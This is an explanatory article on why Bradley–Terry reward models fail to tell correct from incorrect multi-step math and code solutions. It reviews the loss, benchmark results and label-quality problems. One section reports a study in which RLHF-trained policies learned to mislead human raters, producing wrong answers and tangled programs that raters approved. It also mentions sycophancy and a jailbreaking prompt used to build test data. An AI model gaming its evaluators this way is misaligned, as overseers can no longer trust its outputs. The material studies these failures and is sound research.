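# Why Bradley–Terry reward models fall short on multi-step reasoning, and what has been tried instead

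## How a Bradley–Terry reward model is trained and used

A reward model is trained to score a language model's answers. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers or to train the language model itself, which in this setting is called the policy. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the Bradley–Terry reward model as the most common kind. It learns from preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the one that a judge, usually a person, preferred. Bradley–Terry models have often been weak at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones in mathematics, code and other multi-step problems, and researchers disagree about the cause.

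### The 1952 model

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the underlying model in 1952, with food testing in mind. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley traces his interest to sensory testing, where no natural measuring scale exists and tasters judge more easily when given only a few samples at a time. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had reached the same formula in the 1920s while working on chess, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023).

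The model gives each item i a positive strength p_i and sets the probability that i beats j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as an exponential, p_i = exp(r_i), turns this into

P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each side a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring side 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

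### From match results to a training loss

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the Bradley–Terry formula to train neural networks. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and chose the better clip. The researchers then fitted a reward function so that the difference in reward between two clips predicted which one people chose, much as a gap in Elo points predicts the result of a chess game. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to language models that summarize Reddit posts, using a design that has changed little since.

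A Bradley–Terry reward model starts from an ordinary language model. At each position in a text, the language model computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which its final layer turns into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). To make a reward model, developers replace that final layer with a linear layer that outputs a single number, the score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a 2026 guide to models that answer in one pass, gives the score as r = W·h + b, where h is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and answer together. The score depends on the answer only through that one hidden state, however long the answer is.

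*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the same replacement of the output layer, as does *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) for a model with 72 billion parameters. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports training that model for one pass over the human preference pairs because longer training did not help.

A small problem shows what the training does. How many positive integers below 100 are divisible by 3 or 5?

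- Solution A adds the 33 multiples of 3 to the 19 multiples of 5, subtracts the 6 multiples of 15 that it has counted twice, and gets 46, which is right.
- Solution B has the same wording but omits the subtraction, and gets 52.
- Solution C notices that 7 in every 15 consecutive integers qualify. Six full blocks, up to 90, give 42, and the numbers 93, 95, 96 and 99 bring the total to 46.

Suppose a judge prefers answer A to answer B, and the reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.9. The difference is 0.3 and σ(0.3) is 0.574, so the model gives A a 57% chance of being preferred. The Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the score of the preferred answer and r_l the score of the rejected one. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. The loss here is 0.554. It would be 0.854 if the two scores were swapped, and 0.049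 if A scored 3 points higher than B. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over all the pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this training method is logistic regression on reward differences.

How much a pair changes the weights depends on the factor 1 − σ(r_w − r_l). For A and B at these scores the factor is 0.43, and it falls to 0.05 once A leads by 3. It is one half at a tie and rises toward 1 as the model scores the wrong answer further above the right one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* is therefore not quite right to describe the factor as largest for pairs with similar scores, but it is right that pairs the model already separates confidently soon stop contributing.

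### What the formula assumes about judges

In chess it is fairly clear where the randomness comes from, since the stronger player sometimes has a bad day. It is less clear what should be random about two finished texts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, observe that the early papers on learning from human feedback never spelled this out, and they supply assumptions under which the formula holds:

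- Every answer to a given prompt has a fixed utility, a single number that does not depend on who is judging.
- An annotator perceives that utility plus a personal bias, and always picks the answer whose total is higher.
- The difference between an annotator's biases toward the two answers follows a standard logistic distribution, drawn afresh for each pair.

An annotator picks answer 1 over answer 2 when r_1 + b_1 exceeds r_2 + b_2, or equivalently when b_2 − b_1 is less than r_1 − r_2. If b_2 − b_1 follows a standard logistic distribution, the probability of this is σ(r_1 − r_2), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Replacing the logistic noise with Gaussian noise gives an older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data about equally well, so the exact shape of the noise matters little.

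Assigning each item a single fixed utility can misrepresent evaluators who disagree, as one of Bradley and Terry's own examples showed. Two tasters each compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, making five comparisons for each pair of diets. One taster chose the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the other chose it in 7 of 10. The pooled data give the three diets strengths of 0.25, 0.43 and 0.33, which describe neither taster, and Bradley attributed the apparent effect of diet to their disagreement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise argues that, for language models, pooling comparisons from many evaluators yields a score that reflects a particular way of aggregating their views, not a neutral human preference.

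A fixed utility seems harmless on a mathematics problem, because 46 is the right answer for everybody, but the formula doesn't separate annotators' mistakes from a small difference in utility. It assumes that annotators split nearly evenly only when two answers are nearly equal in utility. If 43 annotators in 100 overlook the missing subtraction and choose B, the fitted gap between A and B is about 0.3, the same as if A were only slightly better. Christiano and colleagues partly allowed for carelessness by assuming a 10% chance that a person responds at random, reasoning that human error doesn't vanish even when one option is far better. The loss that Stiennon and colleagues used has no such term, although their labelers agreed with the researchers on only 77% of a sample of summary comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

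### Many matches or only one

The same formula is used to rank chatbots on websites where people vote between the answers of two competing systems, which closely resembles its original use. Each chatbot has its own score, estimated directly from its wins and losses. Sun and colleagues cite one such arena with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. The theoretical minimum number of comparisons for N players grows as N log N, which is in the hundreds for 130 players (up to a constant factor), and the arena far exceeds this minimum.

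Scoring answers differs from ranking players because each answer is compared only once, so N answers yield only N/2 comparisons. Suppose answer A is compared with answer B. If each had its own freely adjustable score, the best fit to that single result would be an infinite gap between them. Hamilton and colleagues state that finite estimates require that, however the players are divided into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. A single match can't meet this condition. Even if A and B had finite scores, an answer C that had never been compared with another would have no score.

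So a reward model learns a function from text to score instead of estimating a separate score for each answer, much as a sports analyst might rate a new team from its players and funding before it has played. Sun and colleagues trace this regression form of the model back to 1973. They also prove that the score differences estimated by a neural network working on fixed numerical representations of the texts approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The proof requires the true reward to vary smoothly over those representations, which seems a strong assumption when one missing subtraction separates a right answer from a wrong one. If A and B have nearly the same representation, a smooth function will give them nearly the same score.

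### Two uses of the score

A developer can use a trained reward model for best-of-N selection, in which the policy produces N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters. If the policy produces A, B and C and the reward model scores B highest, the user receives B's wrong answer, 52, even though A and C are right. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model need not get the preference probabilities right, as long as it ranks answers as the true reward would.

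The other use is reinforcement learning. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the summarization work, the score arrived once, for the whole summary, and Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from it:

R = r − β log(π / π_SFT).

Here π is the probability the current policy gives the summary, π_SFT is the probability under the model that training started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. It also keeps the policy's outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores are less reliable on other text.

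*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) tests its reward models in both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, which is useful because a scoring error has different consequences in each. A mistaken preference for B spoils one answer in best-of-N selection, but in reinforcement learning the same mistake, repeated over many similar problems, trains the policy to leave out the subtraction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that developers fit the reward function to predict comparisons but then use it to train a policy, and a function that predicts comparisons well enough may still produce a poor policy. For problems with a known answer, developers can instead compute a verifiable reward with a fixed check, here by comparing the final number with 46.

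*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs with a Bradley–Terry loss and no separate reward model. DPO replaces the learned score with β times the logarithm of the policy's probability for an answer divided by a reference model's probability for the same answer. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives this expression by solving for the optimal policy under a given reward.

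### What multi-step reasoning changes

The quality of a summary is a matter of degree. Labelers in the Reddit study also rated summaries on seven-point scales for coverage, accuracy and coherence, and a summary that drops one detail is usually a little worse than one that keeps it. Solution B also drops one detail, but that makes it wrong, not just a little worse. In multi-step reasoning, one wrong step can make the whole answer wrong even when every other step is correct.

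Resemblance between texts is also a poor guide to correctness. B is wrong but shares almost all its words with A, so tone, layout, length and apparent confidence can't separate the two. C looks nothing like A and may well differ from it in those same features, yet both are right. To rank the three properly, a reward model without access to the known answer has to detect from the text that the 6 multiples of 15 needed subtracting, or that 52 is too many. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) stresses that a preference label doesn't show which aspect of an answer decided the judgement, so training has to infer it from patterns across many pairs.

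Researchers have proposed five explanations for the weakness of Bradley–Terry reward models on such problems. The first is that human labels can be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may favour a wrong answer for its confident tone. The second is that scoring is relative, so the loss depends only on how far A scores above B, not on whether either is correct. The third is that the loss gives too little weight to pairs like A and B, whose texts are nearly identical. The fourth is that a single score for a whole solution can't mark the line where B goes wrong. The fifth is that a reward model must write out its reasoning before it scores, because otherwise it tends to rely on surface features that merely correlate with the label.

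## What tests of reward models show on mathematics and code

All five explanations rest on the premise that Bradley–Terry reward models do badly on mathematics and code, but how badly they do depends a good deal on the test. Most tests measure pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. Random guessing would get 50%. One of the best scalar reward models of 2024 scored 96% on the reasoning part of one such test and 55% on the programming part of another.

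### RewardBench and its near-perfect scores

RewardBench, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, became the most widely used test of reward models. Its pairs of responses cover chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Each reasoning pair contains a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics or programming problem. *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2024) lists some early reasoning scores, including 74.6% for Starling-RM-7B (7B means 7 billion parameters), 82.0% for UltraRM-13B and 90.3% for Starling-RM-34B.

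Newer models soon passed these. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports reasoning scores of 96.2% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and 99.1% for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. The Skywork model did better on reasoning than on any other part of RewardBench, including safety (90.8%) and difficult chat (87.3%), so RewardBench alone does not show a shortfall in reasoning.

In the mathematics pairs, people wrote the right solutions and a version of GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones, so a reward model can score well by telling human writing from GPT-4's. The formatting also gives away which solution is right. Wu and colleagues point out that the right one often puts its final result inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a box around it, whereas the wrong one puts the result after "# Answer".

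Solution A to the divisibility problem correctly gets 46, while solution B omits a subtraction and gets 52. If only A's answer is boxed, a reward model that has learned to favor boxed answers will rank the two correctly without detecting the missing subtraction. If both answers are boxed, it will do no better than chance.

### How RM-Bench separates style from correctness

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built pairs in which the same model wrote both answers. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers to each problem from OpenAI's GPT-4o, checked them against known answers (for mathematics) or unit tests (for code), and kept one correct and one incorrect answer per problem. This gave them 529 such pairs in mathematics and 228 in code. For chat, they used a jailbreaking prompt to make GPT-4o insert a factual error into a good answer, and human annotators confirmed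 the error. A fourth domain, safety, covers both harmful requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that only sound alarming.

One chat example shows how little a reward model's score can depend on content. The question is about Schrödinger's cat, and the correct answer says that it illustrates quantum superposition. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave this answer 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer, with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, got 4.66.

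To measure this systematically, Liu and colleagues produced every answer in three styles. The original is detailed and uses Markdown, which produces headings, bullets and bold text. GPT-4o made the second version by removing the Markdown without changing the content, and the third by summarizing the answer concisely. Within each style, the right and wrong answers have nearly the same length. In mathematics, the concise versions average 319 tokens for right answers and 321 for wrong ones, and the Markdown versions average 720 for both.

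Three styles of the right answer and three of the wrong one make nine comparisons per problem, which fall into three splits:

- In the easy split, the right answer has the more elaborate style, for instance A in full Markdown against a bare summary of B.
- In the normal split, both answers have the same style.
- In the hard split, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

Random guessing gives 50% on each split. A reward model that always scores the more elaborate style higher, regardless of correctness, would get 100% on the easy split, about 50% on the normal one and 0% on the hard one. Its average would also be about 50%, so an average near chance could come from guessing or from a consistent bias towards elaborate style. Some real models come close to showing this bias. A 13-billion-parameter scalar model trained on votes from the Chatbot Arena website got 88.1%, 50.9% and 13.9%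 on the easy, normal and hard mathematics splits.

### What scalar models scored on RM-Bench in 2024

The best-known number from the RM-Bench paper is 46.6%, which the abstract gives as the average performance of "even state-of-the-art models" under interference from style. It is the hard-split score of a single model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the four domains, though the abstract's wording can suggest an average over many models. That model had the best overall score in the paper, 70.1%, but several others beat it on the hard split.

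The 46.6% average overstates the model's accuracy on mathematics and code. On the hard split, the model scored 33.9% in chat, 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, so its safety score must have been about 93% to bring the average up to 46.6%. In mathematics and code, when a wrong solution was presented more elaborately, the model scored it above the correct one roughly seven times in ten.

The normal split is the better guide to whether a reward model can recognize a correct solution, because style can't help or hurt there. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 96.2% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, got 80.0% on this split in chat, 65.9% in mathematics and 56.9% in code. The code score comes from only 228 programming problems, so its standard error is about 2 to 3 points, depending on how much the comparisons within one problem agree. The model was probably doing better than guessing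 on code, but not by much.

Liu and colleagues write that reward models struggle to exceed 50% even in average accuracy on mathematics and code. That seems right for code but a bit strong for mathematics. The 20 best models in the paper, most of them scalar, averaged 49.6% to 59.4% in code and 51.4% to 71.4% in mathematics, compared with 78.9% to 95.7% in safety. internlm2-7b-reward had the highest mathematics average and scored 67.0% on the hard mathematics split, so style barely reduced its accuracy there. It averaged 49.7% in code.

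Size didn't help much. Nemotron-340B-Reward, over 40 times larger than the Skywork model, averaged 59.8% in mathematics and 59.4% in code. It gives each answer separate scores for correctness and verbosity, which should keep length from affecting the correctness score. But when Liu and colleagues plotted the correctness scores, those for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in mathematics and code, though they separated clearly in safety.

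Using a DPO-trained policy as the reward model didn't help much either. Liu and colleagues compared scalar and DPO models trained on the same four preference datasets, and the DPO model had the higher overall average for every dataset (57.5% to 62.1%, against 52.2% to 60.1%). But the advantage came mostly from chat. In mathematics and code, all eight models scored between 47.8% and 54.3%.

### JudgeBench

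JudgeBench, also from 2024, uses harder questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Each of its 350 main pairs consists of a right and a wrong answer that GPT-4o gave to the same question, so again a reward model can't use authorship to tell them apart, and a scalar model that guessed at random would score 50%. The eight older scalar models in Wu and colleagues' table score between 59.7% and 70.2% on JudgeBench, compared with 89.0% to 95.1% on RewardBench.

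Two benchmarks with different questions therefore show roughly the same result, that scalar models of this generation did much worse when the right and wrong answers came from the same source. JudgeBench is small, though, with 56 mathematics pairs and 42 coding pairs, so a single pair moves the coding score by more than 2 points.

### What has improved since

Overall scores have risen a lot. Wu and colleagues report 82.6% on RM-Bench and 73.4% on JudgeBench for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar model from 2025. Both scores are 10.5 points higher than those of its predecessor of the same size, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which has 72.1% and 62.9%. The RewardBench score rose only from 93.1% to 93.7%. The newer model has a different base language model and different training data (tens of millions of preference pairs that people and language models curated together), so we can't tell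 from these scores which of the two caused the improvement.

An average of 82.6% could still include a weak domain. If the model scores about 95% in safety, as strong models usually do, the other three domains average about 78%, and the table doesn't list their individual scores.

Some evidence on the split comes from a judge that Wu and colleagues trained from the same base model, Qwen3-8B. The judge reads both answers together and outputs a single token, A or B, without writing any reasoning first. It isn't a scalar reward model, because it never scores an answer on its own, but it must still decide in one pass. On RM-Bench it scores 93.1% in safety, 82.7% in chat, 75.7% in mathematics and 64.9% in code.

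Its scores by split are more surprising: 79.4% on easy, 80.1% on normal and 81.5% on hard. The preference for elaborate style has gone, or even slightly reversed, and code still trails chat by 18 points. So a bias toward style can't be the whole reason why reward models do badly on code. (Of the 20,000 pairs in the judge's training set, about 3,000 concern code and 2,400 mathematics, so a shortage of relevant data may be part of it.)

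On JudgeBench, by contrast, the one-token judge does best on mathematics, at 78.4%, followed by coding at 67.9%, knowledge at 62.6% and reasoning at 58.6%. The samples are small, but these results are some reason to doubt that mathematics itself is still the weak point for models that judge in one pass.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) test more directly how much style matters. They trained a scalar model with the Bradley–Terry loss, using Google's Gemma 2 9B and a public Skywork preference dataset. Both date from 2024, so the baseline doesn't reflect the best current models and data. On the normal split, it scored 73.2% in chat, 60.6% in mathematics and 52.2% in code, averaged over five training runs.

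They then tried to remove the preference for style by changing how much each training pair counts. The method, which they call patterning, works in three steps:

1. For each of about 74,500 training pairs, estimate how giving it more weight would change the model's loss on the easy, normal and hard splits of RM-Bench.
2. Compute a set of weights that should raise the loss on the easy split, where a preference for style helps, and lower it on the hard split, where it hurts.
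3. Train the model again from the start with those weights.

After retraining, accuracy on the hard split in chat rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, not far below the retrained model's 74.3% on the normal split. In mathematics, accuracy on the hard split rose from 21.4% to 35.2%, still well below chance, and accuracy on the normal split fell from 60.6% to 58.4%. In code, accuracy barely changed, going from 29.1% to 29.4% on the hard split and from 52.2% to 52.9% on the normal split.

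The chat model may have learned something about content but given more weight to style, so that weakening its style preference improved its judgments. In code, the model seems to have learned very little about content, since its accuracy was barely above chance even when the styles matched. Wang and colleagues computed the weights from RM-Bench itself and then evaluated on it, which is a reason to discount the gains somewhat. If anything, this makes the failure in code more striking, because the method could fit that part of the test directly.

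The table below compares the average accuracy of models that judge in one pass across all three splits of RM-Bench. The third row is calculated from the split scores that Wang and colleagues report for their model before reweighting.

| Model | Source | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | Liu and colleagues | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 |
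| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (scalar) | Wu and colleagues | 66.3 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 94.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B with Bradley–Terry loss (scalar) | Wang and colleagues | 64.5 | 56.9 | 51.4 | 94.5 |
| Qwen3-8B one-token judge (pairwise) | Wu and colleagues | 82.7 | 75.7 | 64.9 | 93.1 |

In every row, the safety score is the highest and the code score is the lowest. The mathematics score is in between, and for the 70-billion-parameter model it is within a point of the chat score.

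### From pairs to picking the best answer

A reward model with good pairwise accuracy can still choose poorly in best-of-N selection. Suppose it ranks a right answer above a wrong one 90% of the time, and the policy has produced one right answer and three wrong ones. The right answer has to score higher than all three. If the comparisons were independent, this would happen 73% of the time, and with 15 wrong answers the right one would score highest only 21% of the time. The true figures would usually be higher, because the right answer has the same score in every comparison and so the comparisons are not independent. But more wrong answers still mean more chances for one of them to outscore the right one.

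RewardBench 2 (2025) mostly gives the reward model four answers, one of them right, so chance is 25%. The Gemma 2 9B model that Wang and colleagues trained scores 77.4% on it, compared with 52.2% on same-style code pairs, where chance is 50%. The two scores are not directly comparable, because RewardBench 2 has no programming section and its average combines mathematics with areas such as factual accuracy, instruction following and safety.

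RewardMATH (2024) compares one correct solution with nine incorrect ones from a variety of language models, which lowers chance accuracy to 10%. It was designed in response to RewardBench's mathematics pairs, particularly their contrast between human and machine authors. The correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (2024) takes questions with checkable answers from existing benchmarks, including competition mathematics and Python programming, and samples 32 answers to each. The same answers are used to measure both pairwise accuracy, for which chance is 50%, and how often the reward model picks a correct answer from N samples as N grows. The second measurement has no single chance level, because a random pick is right as often as the policy that generated the answers.

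A high pairwise score can even go together with selection that does worse than picking at random. Yuan and colleagues had Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small general-purpose language model, answer problems from four benchmarks, and then used reward models to choose among 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers. Starling-RM-34B, with its 90.3% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, did well on three of the four. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, its choices among 16 answers were right 56.5% of the time, against 40.2% for random choice. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it lowered accuracy at every N:

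| Method of choosing (accuracy on MATH, %) | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.5 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 6.5 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Most common answer | 12.1 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 16.8 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 14.3 | 16.2 | 17.1 | 17.3 |
| At least one answer right | 16.9 | 22.7 | 28.9 | 35.5 |

The random row shows that these numbers are noisy, since a random pick should be equally accurate at every N. The gap at N = 16 is small enough that it may be noise, but the gap at N = 2 is harder to explain that way. With two answers, a reward model can only make a difference when exactly one is right. If the true accuracy of a single answer is about 10.3%, the average of the random row, then both answers were right on about 4% of the problems and exactly one was right on about 13%. To end up at 6.5%, Starling-RM-34B must have chosen the right answer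 in only about one in five of those mixed pairs. This rough estimate suggests that the reward model systematically favoured some feature of wording or format that was more common in Mistral's wrong solutions, rather than just failing to recognize correct ones.

Yuan and colleagues' reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, scored 87.0% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, below Starling-RM-34B's 90.3%. When each model selected from 16 Mistral solutions per MATH problem, Eurus-RM-7B was almost 10 percentage points more accurate. But it was only half a point more accurate than taking the most common answer, and it selected a correct solution on fewer than half of the problems for which Mistral had produced one.

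## The view that human preference labels are at fault

On this view, the Bradley–Terry loss works as intended, and the problem is the labels. People can't check a long derivation in the time they have, so they choose the answer that looks better. A reward model that ranks wrong solutions above right ones may therefore be predicting its labels quite accurately.

Solution B shows how easily this can happen. Its two counts and their sum are correct, so a labeler who checks it line by line finds no mistake, because the error is a missing step. Solution A has an extra subtraction that the labeler must understand before approving it. If B also has a bold final answer and a confident closing sentence, a labeler in a hurry may well pick B.

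Suppose a fraction q of labelers choose B. With enough data, minimizing the loss gives σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 − q, so the fitted gap between A and B is log((1 − q)/q). If every labeler can see that A is right but 30% of the labels flip at random, the gap is 0.85 and A still ranks first. If 60% choose B because the missing step is hard to notice, the gap is −0.41 and B ranks first. With more labels of the same kind, the model would only estimate the wrong gap more precisely. This view therefore requires errors that lean toward the wrong answer on some kinds of problem, not just carelessness.

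### How often people approve wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured such errors directly (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They asked people to judge answers whose correctness was already known, on 250 questions for each of two tasks:

- In programming, 10 computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it on test cases of their own. The true verdict came from a fuller set of tests, 34 per problem on average.
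- In question answering, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to check an answer and its supporting argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. The true answers came from several readers without a time limit.

Raters in both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged answers from a 7-billion-parameter policy before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version had written each answer. A false approval in the table is a wrong answer that a rater called correct, counted only on questions that both versions of the policy got wrong.

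| Task and training reward | Rater errors before (%) | Rater errors after (%) | False approvals before (%) | False approvals after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, reward model trained on ratings for this task | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Question answering, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

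Raters already misjudged 31% to 43% of the answers before training, compared with 50% for random guessing. After training, one group did worse than random guessing. The policies' true accuracy barely changed, but raters' approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 points.

The programming result matters most here because it did not involve a Bradley–Terry loss. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they designed a reward to imitate the raters. In a pilot study, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues therefore set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the correlation between raters (0.63) and higher than the correlation between true correctness and the raters' verdicts (0.49).

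Training on a reward that copied superficial checking produced wrong programs that could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote. These programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters found them harder to read and relied more on the tests. Raters spent slightly longer on them than on the earlier programs (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't putting in less effort. When the researchers used full correctness as the reward instead, the policy's wrong answers misled raters far less often. Such a reward can therefore cause this problem without any pairwise loss.

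It's less clear how far these error rates apply to preference pairs. The raters judged one answer at a time, whereas a labeler who sees 46 next to 52 knows that at least one is wrong and has some idea where to look. I expect careful pairwise labeling to produce fewer errors than the table suggests, but many labelers are not careful. Wen and colleagues note that crowdsourced votes often come from anonymous, untrained users who spend about a minute on each.

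### Assertive, agreeable and long answers

Wen and colleagues also cite three 2023 studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, verbose or sycophantic (flattering the user or agreeing with the user's views). This preference affects mathematics when, for instance, a user says the answer is surely 52 and B agrees.

Length is the easiest of these features to measure. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang et al.) cites earlier figures showing that the longer answer is preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. It adds that reward models amplify this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score.

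A reward model can amplify a mild label bias even when it fits the labels accurately, so the amplification doesn't by itself show that the loss is at fault. Suppose labelers prefer the longer answer 60% of the time and the reward model can detect nothing else that predicts the label. The loss is then lowest when the longer answer scores higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This modest lead correctly predicts a 60% chance of winning, but because nothing else affects the score, length determines the whole ranking. A mild bias in the labels therefore does most harm on problems where the model can't detect correctness, which are the ones at issue here.

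Replacing people with a language model doesn't remove the preference for longer answers. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had a 2023 version of GPT-4 compare answers, and it chose detailed answers over ordinary ones and ordinary ones over concise ones. Repeating an answer three times or padding it with loosely related details made that answer lose more often than it won, so the model wasn't rewarding length alone. They conclude that length matters mainly because longer answers carry more information. More information can improve the answer to a travel question, but explaining how B reached 52 in more detail doesn't correct the error.

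### Expert annotators agree, but on what?

The obvious response is to hire better annotators. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did so in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 pairs of answers. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge the 4,918 pairs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and work experience in software engineering to judge the 8,857 coding pairs. Three to five people rated each pair on a scale from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better". They could search the internet but not use language models.

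Agreement was high, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.894 for STEM and 0.897 for code. This measure is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect, and it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

These figures describe the data after filtering, though. For each pair, the researchers kept the three ratings closest to one another and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than 2 points. This would raise kappa regardless of the annotators' skill. Annotators can also agree and be wrong, as they would if three engineers all overlooked the step missing from B.

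The coding labels also reflect more than correctness. Annotators were told to consider whether the code worked, had enough comments and followed an established style. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained only on the coding pairs scored 65.5% on the code part of RM-Bench. The same base model trained only on the STEM pairs scored 68.5%, with about half as much data and no coding specialists. The difference is small for a test with so few programming problems, but one would have expected the model trained on coding pairs to score clearly higher.

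Across all four domains, the coding-only model scored 94.0% when the right answer had the more elaborate style and 52.2% when the wrong answer did. Wang and colleagues suggest that their instructions on style caused this. If so, the annotators made no mistake, because they were asked to judge more than which program works.

Still, the choice of pairs matters a great deal. The same base model scored 84.5% in mathematics and 69.3% in code on RM-Bench when trained on the general, STEM and coding pairs together, but 69.3% and 60.6% when trained on Skywork's 2024 preference data. The two datasets differ in prompts and answers as well as labels, so the gap is stronger evidence that the data is at fault than that the annotators are.

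### Keeping the loss and changing the pairs

If the labels are at fault, developers can keep the Bradley–Terry loss and train on better pairs. For problems with a known answer, the simplest change is to use correctness pairs. A developer samples several solutions from a policy, checks each final answer against the known answer, and pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Eurus-RM-7B, which did better at selection than its RewardBench score suggested, was trained partly on such pairs.

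Correctness pairs also contain errors. A solution might happen to reach 46 by adding 33 and 19 and then subtracting 6 for a bad reason, perhaps because it miscounts the multiples of 5, and the check would mark it as right.

The choice of wrong solution in the pair also matters. One that guesses 30 with no working is easy to tell from A, so the pair soon stops contributing to training. Solution B is a hard negative, a wrong answer that is difficult to tell from a right one, so its pair keeps contributing until the model learns some feature that separates B from A.

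The third change is to balance style within the pairs. Suppose that in 60% of pairs only the right answer has its result in a box, and in the other 40% only the wrong one does. A model that can use only the box minimizes its loss by scoring boxed answers 0.41 higher, just as with length. At 50% each way, the best difference is 0, so the box is useless as a cue. Developers can produce such pairs by rewriting the answers in several styles, as was done for RM-Bench.

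Checks like these work only when the answer is known. For other problems, this view implies that developers should search existing preference data on a large scale for bad labels and remove or correct them.

### How Skywork-Reward-V2 curates its data

The largest published effort of this kind is by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. About a third of the pairs concern coding and 7.5% mathematics. Curation has two stages, and people take part only in the first, which covers about a million pairs in eight rounds. A round goes roughly as follows:

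1. Language models describe each pair. They record the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what qualities the user wants, and a guideline for judging this particular pair.
2. People verify the labels of some pairs with these descriptions at hand. They have to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to execute code, but the final judgment is theirs. These pairs form the "gold" set, which serves as a test.
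3. The researchers train a Bradley–Terry reward model on the "silver" set, whose labels come from language models, and keep the version that best predicts the gold labels.
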